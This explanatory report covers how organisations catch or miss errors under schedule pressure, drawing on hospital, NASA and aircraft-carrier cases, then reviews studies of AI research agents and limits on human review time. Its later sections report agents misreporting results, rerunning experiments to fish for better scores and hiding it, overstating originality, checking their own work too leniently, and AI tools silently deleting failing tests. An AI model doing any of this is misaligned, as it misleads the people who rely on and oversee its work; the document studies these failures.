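A better success rate can also mean that the checks have become easier to pass. Kim's foreword to the DORA report mentions AI tools that silently deleted tests, and deleting tests that would have failed raises the success rate. CircleCI's customers were running more checks on each change, so easier checks are less likely to explain the whole recovery. But the success rate reflects problems that the checks found before release, so it can't show how many faults reached users.

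## How organisations catch errors or miss them

Automated checks find the faults that somebody thought to test for. Many others are found only when a person notices something odd. That person then has to report the problem, and someone with authority has to believe the report and be able to stop the work. If each of these four steps happens 80% of the time, the organisation acts on about 41% of these errors (0.8⁴). If pressure lowers each rate to 70%, the share falls to 24%.

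Speed can interfere with every step of catching an error. People in a hurry check less of the work and so notice fewer errors. Reporting an error takes time and may delay colleagues. A manager with a deadline has a reason to doubt bad news, and stopping is more disruptive when other teams are waiting for the result. Small batches and fast feedback make errors easier to notice, but a manager may still ignore the reports.

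### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how organisations learn, found that hospital units with better leadership had more drug errors on record, although she had expected them to make fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, describes her study of eight units chosen at random from two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days.

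Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists filled in a survey about their units. Units whose members thought well of their nurse manager, their colleagues and their own performance had higher error rates, with correlations of about 0.75. Edmondson suspected that these units were more willing to report errors, and she tested the idea by separating errors according to how the investigators had learned of them:

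| Correlation with the nurse manager's | Coaching | Direction-setting |
|---|---|---|
| All detected errors | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Errors known only from voluntary reports | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Errors that chart review also found | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Investigators can find an error in a chart even if nobody wants to admit it. If well-led units had really made many more errors, chart review should have shown this about as clearly as the voluntary reports did. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions showed no link with leadership, which counts against the idea that the well-led units simply had sicker patients.

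Another researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, visited the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse there who had made a mistake recalled feeling like a naughty two-year-old. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Wards of the same hospital could differ in this way, so an institution's good reputation is weak evidence about any one team.

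With only eight units, even a gap as wide as that between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors that came to light, so she did not establish that the open units were safer.

Still, the study gives another reason to distrust counts of caught errors, because they also depend on whether people speak up. If a manager speeds up a team and shows irritation when anyone raises a problem, reports could fall, and the manager might conclude that the faster pace did no harm. Edmondson did not measure workload, so the study does not show how often this happens.

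### When problems arrive faster than people can solve them

People who are willing to speak up may still have more problems than they can handle. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, modelled a team that faces a steady stream of interruptions, each of which it knows how to deal with. One example is the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The crew of one plane was coping with a diverted flight, a limit on working hours, a narrow runway, garbled radio messages and a drifting cloud. None of these was very unusual, but together they absorbed the crew's attention, and the captain began to take off without clearance.

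In the model, problems that the team hasn't solved form a backlog, which grows when new ones arrive faster than the team solves old ones. The backlog creates stress:

stress = (backlog ÷ target time for clearing it) ÷ normal solving rate

Suppose a team normally solves 10 problems an hour and wants to clear its backlog within an hour. Its stress is 1 when 10 problems are waiting and 2 when 20 are. Moderate stress makes people work faster. When stress gets too high, they lose track of what they are doing, fail to recall things they know, and make mistakes that leave the original problem unsolved, so they solve fewer problems an hour.

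Any curve that rises and then falls like this can produce the same pattern. For example, the team might solve B × (40 − B) ÷ 30 problems an hour when B problems are waiting, and none when 40 or more are waiting, while new problems arrive at 10 an hour.

| Problems waiting | Solved per hour | What happens to the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | Stays the same |
| 20 | 13.3 | Shrinks |
| 30 | 10.0 | Balanced, but any change grows |
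| 36 | 4.8 | Grows |

The team starts with 10 problems waiting and solves new ones as fast as they arrive, at 10 an hour. If 18 extra problems arrive at once, the backlog jumps to 28. The team then solves 11.2 an hour and slowly recovers. If 22 extra problems arrive instead, the backlog jumps to 32 and the team solves only 8.5 an hour. The backlog keeps growing, which adds stress and slows the team further. About two hours later, 40 problems are waiting, the team is solving none, and the backlog grows by 10 an hour without limit.

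A faster pace of work reduces the team's ability to absorb a surge long before output falls. If problems arrive at 13 an hour instead of 10, the backlog settles at about 17 and the team solves 13 an hour, so it looks more productive. But the backlog at which collapse begins has dropped from 30 to about 23. A surge of seven problems can now start a collapse, when it used to take more than 20. If problems arrive faster than 13.3 an hour, the team cannot keep up.

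Rudolph and Repenning's own simulation was just as sensitive. The simulated team recovered when the rate of new problems doubled for one minute, but collapsed when it rose by 120%. In two other runs with the same average rate, the team coped in the first but collapsed in the second, where the variability of arrivals was doubled.

Once a collapse has begun, returning to the normal workload is not enough to reverse it. With 36 problems waiting, the team in the example can recover only if fewer than 4.8 new ones arrive per hour. Stopping to rethink, which is good advice for an unfamiliar problem, lets the backlog grow. Rudolph and Repenning therefore recommend rules that people set in advance and follow without question, such as the hour at which climbers on Everest must turn back.

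The model is a theory, and simulations can't show how often real teams behave this way. Its stress curve comes from experiments in which mice were given electric shocks, and critics dispute how widely it applies. Rudolph and Repenning defend it only for problems that people must solve within minutes or a few hours, so a research backlog that lasts for weeks may not cause the same collapse.

They also assume that the team discovers its mistakes immediately and can't safely ignore a problem. But a reviewer with 40 papers waiting can approve them all after a glance. The backlog disappears and the process looks under control, even though reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors. An overloaded group of researchers may be more likely to fail this way than to collapse visibly.

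### Schedule pressure and the space shuttle

NASA lost two space shuttles with their crews, and investigators found schedule pressure in both cases. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, when rubber O-ring seals failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that even nine missions a year had strained the system. Some contract employees were working 72 hours a week or more, and technicians had taken 45 parts for Challenger from other shuttles because spare parts were scarce.

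Shuttle flights were so close together that NASA held the main safety review for Challenger's last mission while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining the previous mission's boosters and found O-ring erosion. The launch was still nine days away, but no rule required NASA to consider such inspections before flying again.

More time would not necessarily have saved Challenger, because engineers had already noticed and reported the problem but couldn't stop the launch. They had seen eroded O-rings after earlier flights, but managers had come to treat the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On a call the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought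 to invite a safety representative to the call.

Columbia was lost in 2003 in a similar way. A piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was trying to complete ten flights in less than 16 months to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

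Foam had also come off three months earlier, on a flight in October 2002. For the first time after a known loss from that part of the tank, managers did not classify it as an anomaly, the category for serious problems. They asked for an explanation but set the deadline after the next launch. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the foam would stay on, but its calculation left out three known losses and did not account for flights without usable pictures. The board estimated that foam came off on about 10% of flights.

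Engineers noticed the strike on Columbia the day after launch. Managers declined to request pictures of the wing from orbit, and the board found that they worried more about delays to the next mission than about danger to this one. After a similar strike in 1988, mission control had asked the crew to inspect the damage straight away.

Bad news about the schedule did not reach managers either. Cowing (2003) reports in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* that, according to the board's chairman, every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker described a lot of it. The board judged that the evidence supported the workers, but concluded only that the deadline "may have begun to influence" decisions.

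### Faster, better, cheaper

In the 1990s NASA also tried to send more unmanned spacecraft to Mars and beyond, with smaller budgets, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". After a run of failures in 1999, the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) reviewed six missions, three successful and three not:

| Mission | Result | Project manager | Margins for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Success | Experienced | Adequate |
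| Mars Pathfinder | Success | Experienced | Adequate |
| Deep Space 1 | Success | Inexperienced, with help from senior managers | Inadequate until NASA delayed the launch and cut the goals |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Failure | Inexperienced | Inadequate |
| Mars Polar Lander | Failure | Inexperienced | Inadequate |
| Deep Space 2 | Failure | Inexperienced | Inadequate |

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter because the spacecraft's builder, Lockheed Martin, supplied navigation data in English units when NASA had specified metric ones. Navigators saw the effects during the journey to Mars but did not trace their cause. They were short of staff and training and did not understand the spacecraft well.

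The Polar Lander was most probably lost because a false signal from its legs shut down the engines before it reached the ground. A test could have revealed the fault, but engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly for it, and nobody repeated the test after correcting the wiring. Because the team had recorded no problem in the original test, the lander looked safer than it was.

The team blamed the combination of a fixed launch date, budget, rocket and set of scientific goals. When a project can't change any of these, unexpected difficulties use up its margins, and after that only the risk can grow. The orbiter and the lander together cost about $190 million to develop, slightly less than Pathfinder alone, although they carried about three times as much scientific equipment. The team estimated that the two were underfunded by at least 30%.

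Growth in the number of projects made this worse. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the missions, had been handling one to four projects at a time. Within three years it was handling 10 to 15, while experienced managers were retiring. Senior staff could have checked newer managers' work, but they had more projects to watch. The laboratory also tried to please headquarters and did not state the risks plainly, which headquarters took as agreement that the plan was workable.

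The team's main advice was not to launch a spacecraft until it is ready, even though missing a chance to reach Mars means waiting about 26 months. It did not reject fast, cheap missions. Spaceflight Now reported that NASA's follow-up review also called the approach valid "if properly applied" and accepted that some missions would still fail. Accepting some failures can be reasonable for unmanned probes, since several cheap missions with a few losses may return more science than one expensive success, but it would be a poor policy where a single failure is catastrophic.

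### The trouble with learning from disasters

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened, can make an ambiguous warning look obvious to accident investigators. The Columbia board wrote that "in retrospect" the foam loss of October 2002 was a strong signal. But if foam came off on 10% of 113 flights, it did so about 11 times, and one of those losses destroyed a shuttle. A manager who expected the next foam loss to be harmless would usually have been right. That would still have been a bad reason to fly with seven lives at stake, but the danger was less obvious then than it looks now.

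Some of the evidence dates from before the accident, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. A chart from December 2002 showed that the schedule had no slack left. While Columbia was in orbit, the manager who led the mission team wrote in an email that the argument for flying despite the foam problem had been "lousy". She had been at the meeting where it was accepted and had not objected.

The cases are also a skewed sample, because commissions rarely study rushed projects that go well. Heavy schedule pressure in 80% of failed projects would be little evidence that pressure causes failure if it were equally common in successful ones. The Mars review is more informative than the shuttle investigations because it included successes. But the reviewers knew which missions had failed when they judged the margins, and the failed missions were short of money and experience as well as time. The disasters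 show how haste can defeat each safeguard, but not how often it does.

### Aircraft carriers

Some organisations work fast and have few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes one example, US Navy aircraft carriers, based on the researchers' time aboard several of them. Planes take off and land in quick succession on a short deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is young and new to the job.

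Even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck who sees a danger must halt flight operations, without asking permission. Superiors may review the decision afterwards, but they don't punish anyone for being wrong, and they often publicly praise those who were right. A false alarm therefore causes a short delay and has little consequence for the sailor. At NASA, by contrast, engineers had to persuade managers before anything stopped.

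Many people also check each step. Before a plane lands on an aircraft carrier, separate teams adjust the four machines that control the cables that catch it, based on its weight and speed. Up to a dozen people may listen to the settings over the radio for anything unexpected. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, with no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that six or seven serious errors of this kind had happened across the whole fleet in 20 years.

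The speed depends on slack and practice. Units normally work below full capacity so they can take over from one another, and crews train for months before a deployment. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the researchers thought the risks were visibly higher.

The researchers also chose these organisations for their unusually good records, and did not compare them with similar ones that had many accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research covered only parts of larger organisations. Flight operations are a small part of what happens on a carrier, and the rest may be less reliable. The records are incomplete too, because crews do not have to report a wrong setting that somebody corrects in time. Without those reports, nobody can calculate how often the checks worked or whether near misses were becoming more common.

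Carrier crews have another advantage over researchers. They know what a correct landing looks like, and they see the result within seconds.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises his argument that several small failures, each harmless alone, can combine in ways the designers did not foresee. Such accidents are most likely in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in unfamiliar or hidden ways. Tight coupling means that there is no slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow considered major accidents practically inevitable in these systems, however well people run them.

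High-reliability research, which includes the carrier studies, puts more weight on what people do. It holds that training, cross-checking and the freedom to stop work can keep accidents rare even in dangerous, fast-moving systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* criticises both approaches and calls Perrow's theory needlessly pessimistic about people's ability to deal with these difficulties.

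Perrow's theory implies that faster work makes accidents more likely, because a faster schedule removes slack and more simultaneous projects create more ways for failures to combine. Adding checks would help less than people hope, since they are extra parts that can themselves fail or interact. High-reliability research implies that an organisation can keep its accident rate low if it expands training and checking along with its output, but should expect more accidents if it speeds up by cutting training and checking.

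NASA's experience suggests that organisations partly choose how tightly their work is coupled. Before the space station, NASA could postpone one shuttle flight and launch another in the meantime. Station flights had to go in a fixed order, so delaying one by a week could delay the programme by months. The shuttle was the same, but the new schedule had made the work more tightly coupled. Rudolph and Repenning's model leads to a similar conclusion, because the same team can absorb a surge when lightly loaded but collapse under it when busy.

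Research is usually loosely coupled. Colleagues may have months to question a paper before anyone acts on it, and its authors can withdraw it. If an AI developer immediately uses each result to train the next model, people have much less time to object.

In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) connects the two theories by proposing that organisations collect reports of minor incidents and correct their causes before they combine into something worse. This works only if people keep reporting as the pace rises. If a group doubles its output at the same quality and stays equally open about mistakes, its reports should roughly double.

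## What errors AI research agents make

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, AI research agents misreported something about their work in most of the papers they wrote. The rate varies widely between models and is much lower for the newest ones. Repeating an experiment exposes some kinds of error but reproduces others exactly.

### Early systems

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024, was one of the first systems to take a machine-learning project from an idea to a finished paper. When Beel and colleagues tested it in 2025, coding errors stopped five of its twelve experiments, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new.

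MLR-Bench, another test from 2025, gave agents research topics from machine-learning workshops. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of the coding agents' tasks. That figure includes experiments that ran but gave invalid results, so it doesn't show how often the agents made numbers up.

### True numbers attached to the wrong claim

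Lee and colleagues ran a larger test, published in October 2026. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 projects, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. The judge failed 114 of the 135 papers (84%) on integrity, which covers whether a paper truthfully describes what the agent did. None of the papers met all the scientists' conditions.

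The 84% failure rate makes the results seem worse than they were, because a paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 integrity criteria. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would pass only about 15% of the time. Many failures were also fairly small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them.

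Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, investigated whether the agents had invented their unsupported numbers. They reanalysed all 540 of the judge's reports, four for each paper, and then traced 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction mistakes. The other 211 were reported results:

| What the agent's files contained | Results |
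|---|---|
| The reported value, for the quantity the paper described | 158 |
| The reported value, but for a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| No source for the value | 6 |

Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 (89%) were real numbers attached to the wrong claim. Adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample lowers that share to 81%. The other six were not necessarily invented, since some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others without saving them. The adjusted figures also imply that about a quarter to a third of all the results in these papers lacked support.

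The misplaced numbers came from many sources. One paper gave 0.045 as its method's error, but that was the standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline method's score as the new method's score. A third reported one run's result as the average of three. One agent reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only matching number in its files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. In a safety test, a similar error could give a dangerous model the score of a harmless one.

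Two of the study's authors labelled the numbers. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers, only 75% of the new labels matched the old ones. All the papers came from a single benchmark, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Nobody has shown how to make agents commit fewer of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them, but did not test this. They built a program that detects some of the errors. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on matching values in the files, and checks whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 (92%) had the right source. But it certified only about a third of the sound results, so a failure to certify a number is weak evidence against it.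 Searching the files for the number alone is almost useless, because that test accepted at least 87% of the unsupported results.

### Overstated results

A paper can also mislead even when every number in it is real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, October 2026) describes such a case. Owen and Bye asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train a model, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

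GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's improvement, and 15% after the researchers excluded gains from repeated runs and accounted for its slower training. Fable 5 reported a gain in its write-up, but its method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. In its log, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own. In their write-ups, both agents also overstated how original their methods were.

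An AI research agent can mistake chance for improvement by comparing the best of several runs of a new method with a single run of the old one. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points above. Faster and cheaper experiments make this mistake easier to make, because the agent can run more attempts.

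GPT-6 Astra did better on the same task, but its training data probably included the human researchers' paper. The model based its method on theirs and did not mention them.

### Flawed designs

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, first published in July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took a research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

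The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The agents made errors in choosing experiments and drawing conclusions. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tabular data can handle. It tried six measures based on the model's internal workings, found that none was better than existing methods, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent studied the personalities that language models adopt. It tested a few seemingly hand-picked traits, using a measure that the reviewer thought might be circular.

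An agent can make a safety error by concluding too much from negative results. For example, it might run six tests for a hidden goal, find nothing and conclude that the model has no such goal. That conclusion can be wrong even if each test is accurate.

The agents also hurried unnecessarily. The one studying personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. But more effort might not have solved the problem. When Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about data to GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes. In trial runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning wrote worse papers and skimmed the literature, but its main failures were the same as with reasoning, so a lack of reasoning was not the main cause of the poor designs.

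Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. Subagents working for the main agent invented or misreported a result five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. However, the count would not include any misreport that both the main agent and the researchers missed.

The same model, Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in Lee and colleagues' test. The instruction to double-check may explain some of the difference. The method of checking probably matters too, because Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while Lee and colleagues' judge failed a paper for any mismatch with the records.

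The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way. Some of the team had also publicly doubted that AI research will soon accelerate rapidly without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced how they read the results. The team released the reviews and many of the logs so that others can check the findings.

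### What a rerun would expose

The most obvious way to check an experiment is to run the code again, which agents make cheap. How much this helps depends on the error:

| Error | Example | Would a rerun expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed execution | Code that crashes, as in five of the AI Scientist's experiments | Yes |
| Invented result | A number that no experiment produced | Yes, if someone compares the new results with the paper |
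| True number, wrong claim | Another method's score reported for the new one | Only if someone traces the number to the right run |
| Overclaiming | The best of many similar runs, or an old idea presented as new | Fresh runs would expose a lucky score, but not a false claim of originality |
| Flawed design | A sweeping conclusion from six measures | No, because the same experiment gives the same result |

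Crashes are the easiest errors to find, but they don't count as safety errors. A flawed design can produce a reassuring result every time.

A rerun can also fail to reveal missing work. In Lee and colleagues' test, Fable 5 planned to try four variants of a method at two settings each, but its script included only one of the settings. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run. This check used the script's list instead of the original plan, so the two had correlated errors. The check reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues read the logs behind 64 of the papers and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58.

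Outsiders often can't repeat an AI research agent's run exactly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the logs or random starting values needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Lee and colleagues gave successive models from two companies the same 15 projects, which makes their study the best available comparison between generations:

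| Model, oldest first within each company | Papers that failed on integrity | Integrity criteria passed | Papers with numbers that contradicted the records | Papers with inadequate analysis or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 15 | 65% | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 15 | 60% | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 15 | 90% | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 15 | 89% | 3 | 10 |
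| GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 15 | 98% | 0 | 8 |

Errors per paper fell substantially in both model families, though Opus 5 did no better than Opus 4.8. Misreported numbers declined much faster than poor analysis. None of GPT-6 Astra's papers had numbers that contradicted its records, but more than half had inadequate analysis or explanation. This fits the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that training removes the mistakes reviewers can easily notice and leaves others, though the test doesn't show whether training is the reason.

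The better agents also worked faster. The median running time was 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. At those speeds, both models would produce about one paper that fails on integrity for every five hours of work, because GPT-6 Astra's lower error rate per paper almost exactly offsets its higher output.

Across all nine agents, papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, and those that failed took 9.2. Running time made no detectable difference once Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for which agent wrote each paper and which project it was working on, so the gap doesn't show that working faster makes an agent more accurate. Each agent also chose when to stop, so the results don't show that rushing an agent would be harmless.

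GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers along with everyone else's, which is one reason for caution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra, but both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's models, followed by Anthropic's and then models with freely downloadable weights. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the pass rates.

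The improvement in Opus 5.5 is less certain. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 12% for Opus 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. It certified 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76% for GPT-6 Astra, although the 76% comes from only four papers. The AI judge had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 may report its main results correctly and be less careful with the rest.

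A model's record in one kind of work can also be a poor predictor of its behavior in another. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of the more accurate papers in Lee and colleagues' test, but in June 2026 METR detected more cheating on software tasks by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

### Comparison with human researchers

None of these studies provides a comparable human error rate. Nobody asked human scientists to do the same 15 projects and then compared their papers with their files. Owen and Bye compared the agents' methods with a human method, but they measured performance, not how often people misreport their work.

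The nearest figure comes from psychology. In 2016, Nuijten and colleagues used a program called statcheck to recalculate about 250,000 p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that about half of the papers checked contained at least one p-value that did not match the other statistics reported with it.

That is lower than the 84% of agents' papers that failed on integrity, but the two tests measure different things. Statcheck looks for contradictions within a paper, so it would miss a correct number copied from the wrong experiment. It also runs only one kind of check, while the agents' papers had to pass about 18. The human papers had been through peer review, and their authors could have abandoned projects that went badly, whereas the agents had to submit something for every project. A fair comparison would give people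 and agents the same questions, keep all their files, and have someone trace the numbers without knowing who wrote each paper.

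## Who checks the work: limited human time and AI checkers

A careful reader with the right files can find many of the errors that AI research agents make, but agents produce papers faster than people can read them. AI checkers can review some of the papers that people don't have time to read, and they help most when they find errors that people miss.

### When output outgrows review time

Suppose that in every hour of review, a reviewer has the same chance of finding each error that remains. After h hours, the reviewer will have found this share of the errors:

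detection rate = 1 − exp(−λh)

Here λ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. If λ is 0.3, the reviewer finds 26% of the errors in the first hour and 26% of the remaining errors in each hour after that.

Suppose a research group produces 100 outputs a month, averaging 0.2 errors each, and has 500 hours of reviewers' time. AI agents then raise its output fivefold without changing the quality of the work.

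| | 100 outputs, 5 hours each | 500 outputs, 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 78% | 26% |
| Errors caught | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| Errors escaped | 4.5 | 74.1 |
| Escaped per 100 outputs | 4.5 | 14.8 |

The reviewers catch more errors than before because they find over three times as many in the first hour on a paper as in the fifth. A manager who counted only caught errors might think checking had improved. The group would need five times as much review time to bring the rate back to 4.5 per 100 outputs, and more than ten times as much to bring the monthly total back to 4.5, because each output would then require over ten hours.

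The formula probably overstates how many errors quick reviews catch, since it assumes that reviewers start finding errors immediately. If they spend the first half hour working out what the paper is about, they find only 14% of the errors in a one-hour review and miss 17.2 errors per 100 outputs.

If an AI checker also reads every output and finds 60% of the errors, including 60% of those that people miss, the number that escape falls from 14.8 to 5.9 per 100 outputs, close to the original rate. But people and AI models may find the same errors easy to catch. In the extreme case, both would rank errors in the same order of difficulty, so whichever found fewer would catch none that the other missed.

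| Escaped errors per 100 outputs | No AI checker | AI checker independent of people | AI checker finds the same errors easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours of human review | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 hour of human review | 14.8 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

With complete overlap, the AI checker is useless to a group that can spend five hours on each output. It still helps the overloaded group, but its own reviewers no longer add anything. A checker's overall detection rate can therefore be misleading. The more useful figure is the share of errors missed by people that the checker finds.

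### Submissions, reviewers and hours

Scientific output is growing unusually fast. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites publishers' figures showing that submissions to Elsevier's journals rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and submissions to Springer Nature's rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew by 4% to 6% a year.

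In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted papers on the preprint server arXiv. Submissions in the first eight months of 2026 were 26.8% higher than in the same months of 2025, and listings in mathematics were 33.5% higher. The share of mathematics authors with at least five papers in those eight months rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. Mathematics grew about 12% more than trends in other fields would predict. Nee and colleagues think AI is a likely reason, partly because computers can check much of the work in mathematics, but their method measures only the unusual growth, not its cause.

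Editors also find it harder to recruit reviewers. In one large submission system, according to Achim, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. However, the number of invitations more than doubled, so reviewers agreed to at least as many reviews in total. They seem to be refusing more often mainly because editors are asking more often. The trend is older than generative AI. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

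Some institutions have kept the number of reviews in line with submissions. ICLR, a leading AI conference, received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026 (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, *To Err Is Human*, 2025). Liu and colleagues report that the 2026 conference obtained 76,139 reviews, or nearly four per paper. That total doesn't show how long the reviewers spent on each paper or how well they knew the subject. Expertise can matter as much as time, since an expert may assess in minutes a claim that would take a novice days (Celik and Al-Hashimi, *Managing Verification Debt*, 2026).

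Scientists who use AI have to check its output before anyone else sees it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who said AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its work. By their own estimates, most still saved time overall, but the survey did not test whether they checked enough.

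Gusev and Bernal Neira had a worse version of this problem. They gave groups of AI agents broad topics in optimisation and physical science, and told them to make progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, draft papers and proofs that the two researchers would need at least several months to review them. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but any errors could be concentrated in the rest, especially if they began with the work they understood best.

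### How cheap production can misdirect reviewers

In the capacity model, every output gets an equal share of the reviewers' time. Editors try to do better by giving more attention to the most promising work. In Achim's theoretical model, this can become harder when work is easier to produce, even if the number of researchers stays the same.

Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how large and ambitious the project is. A larger project has more potential value but takes reviewers longer to check. Researchers want thorough reviews because they care about having their results confirmed. The editor announces in advance how closely reviewers will examine projects of each size.

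While research is expensive, scope is a useful signal. A weaker researcher could submit a large project to get the review intended for stronger ones, but would do so only if the better review were worth the additional work. To keep the two groups apart, the editor has to satisfy this condition:

value of the better review to a weaker researcher ≤ extra cost of producing the larger project

Suppose the better review is worth 10 units more to the weaker researcher, and a larger project takes 15 units more effort than a small one. The weaker researcher stays with a small project. If AI cuts the extra effort to 5 units, the weaker researcher gains by submitting a larger project, as stronger researchers do. The editor could require twice as much additional work, which would raise the extra effort back to 10 units, but reviewers would have to read all of it. Or the editor could narrow the difference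 between the two reviews until it was worth no more than 5 units. Strong work would then get less scrutiny than it deserved, and weak work would get more. In both cases, the value of the research that reviewers confirm per hour would fall.

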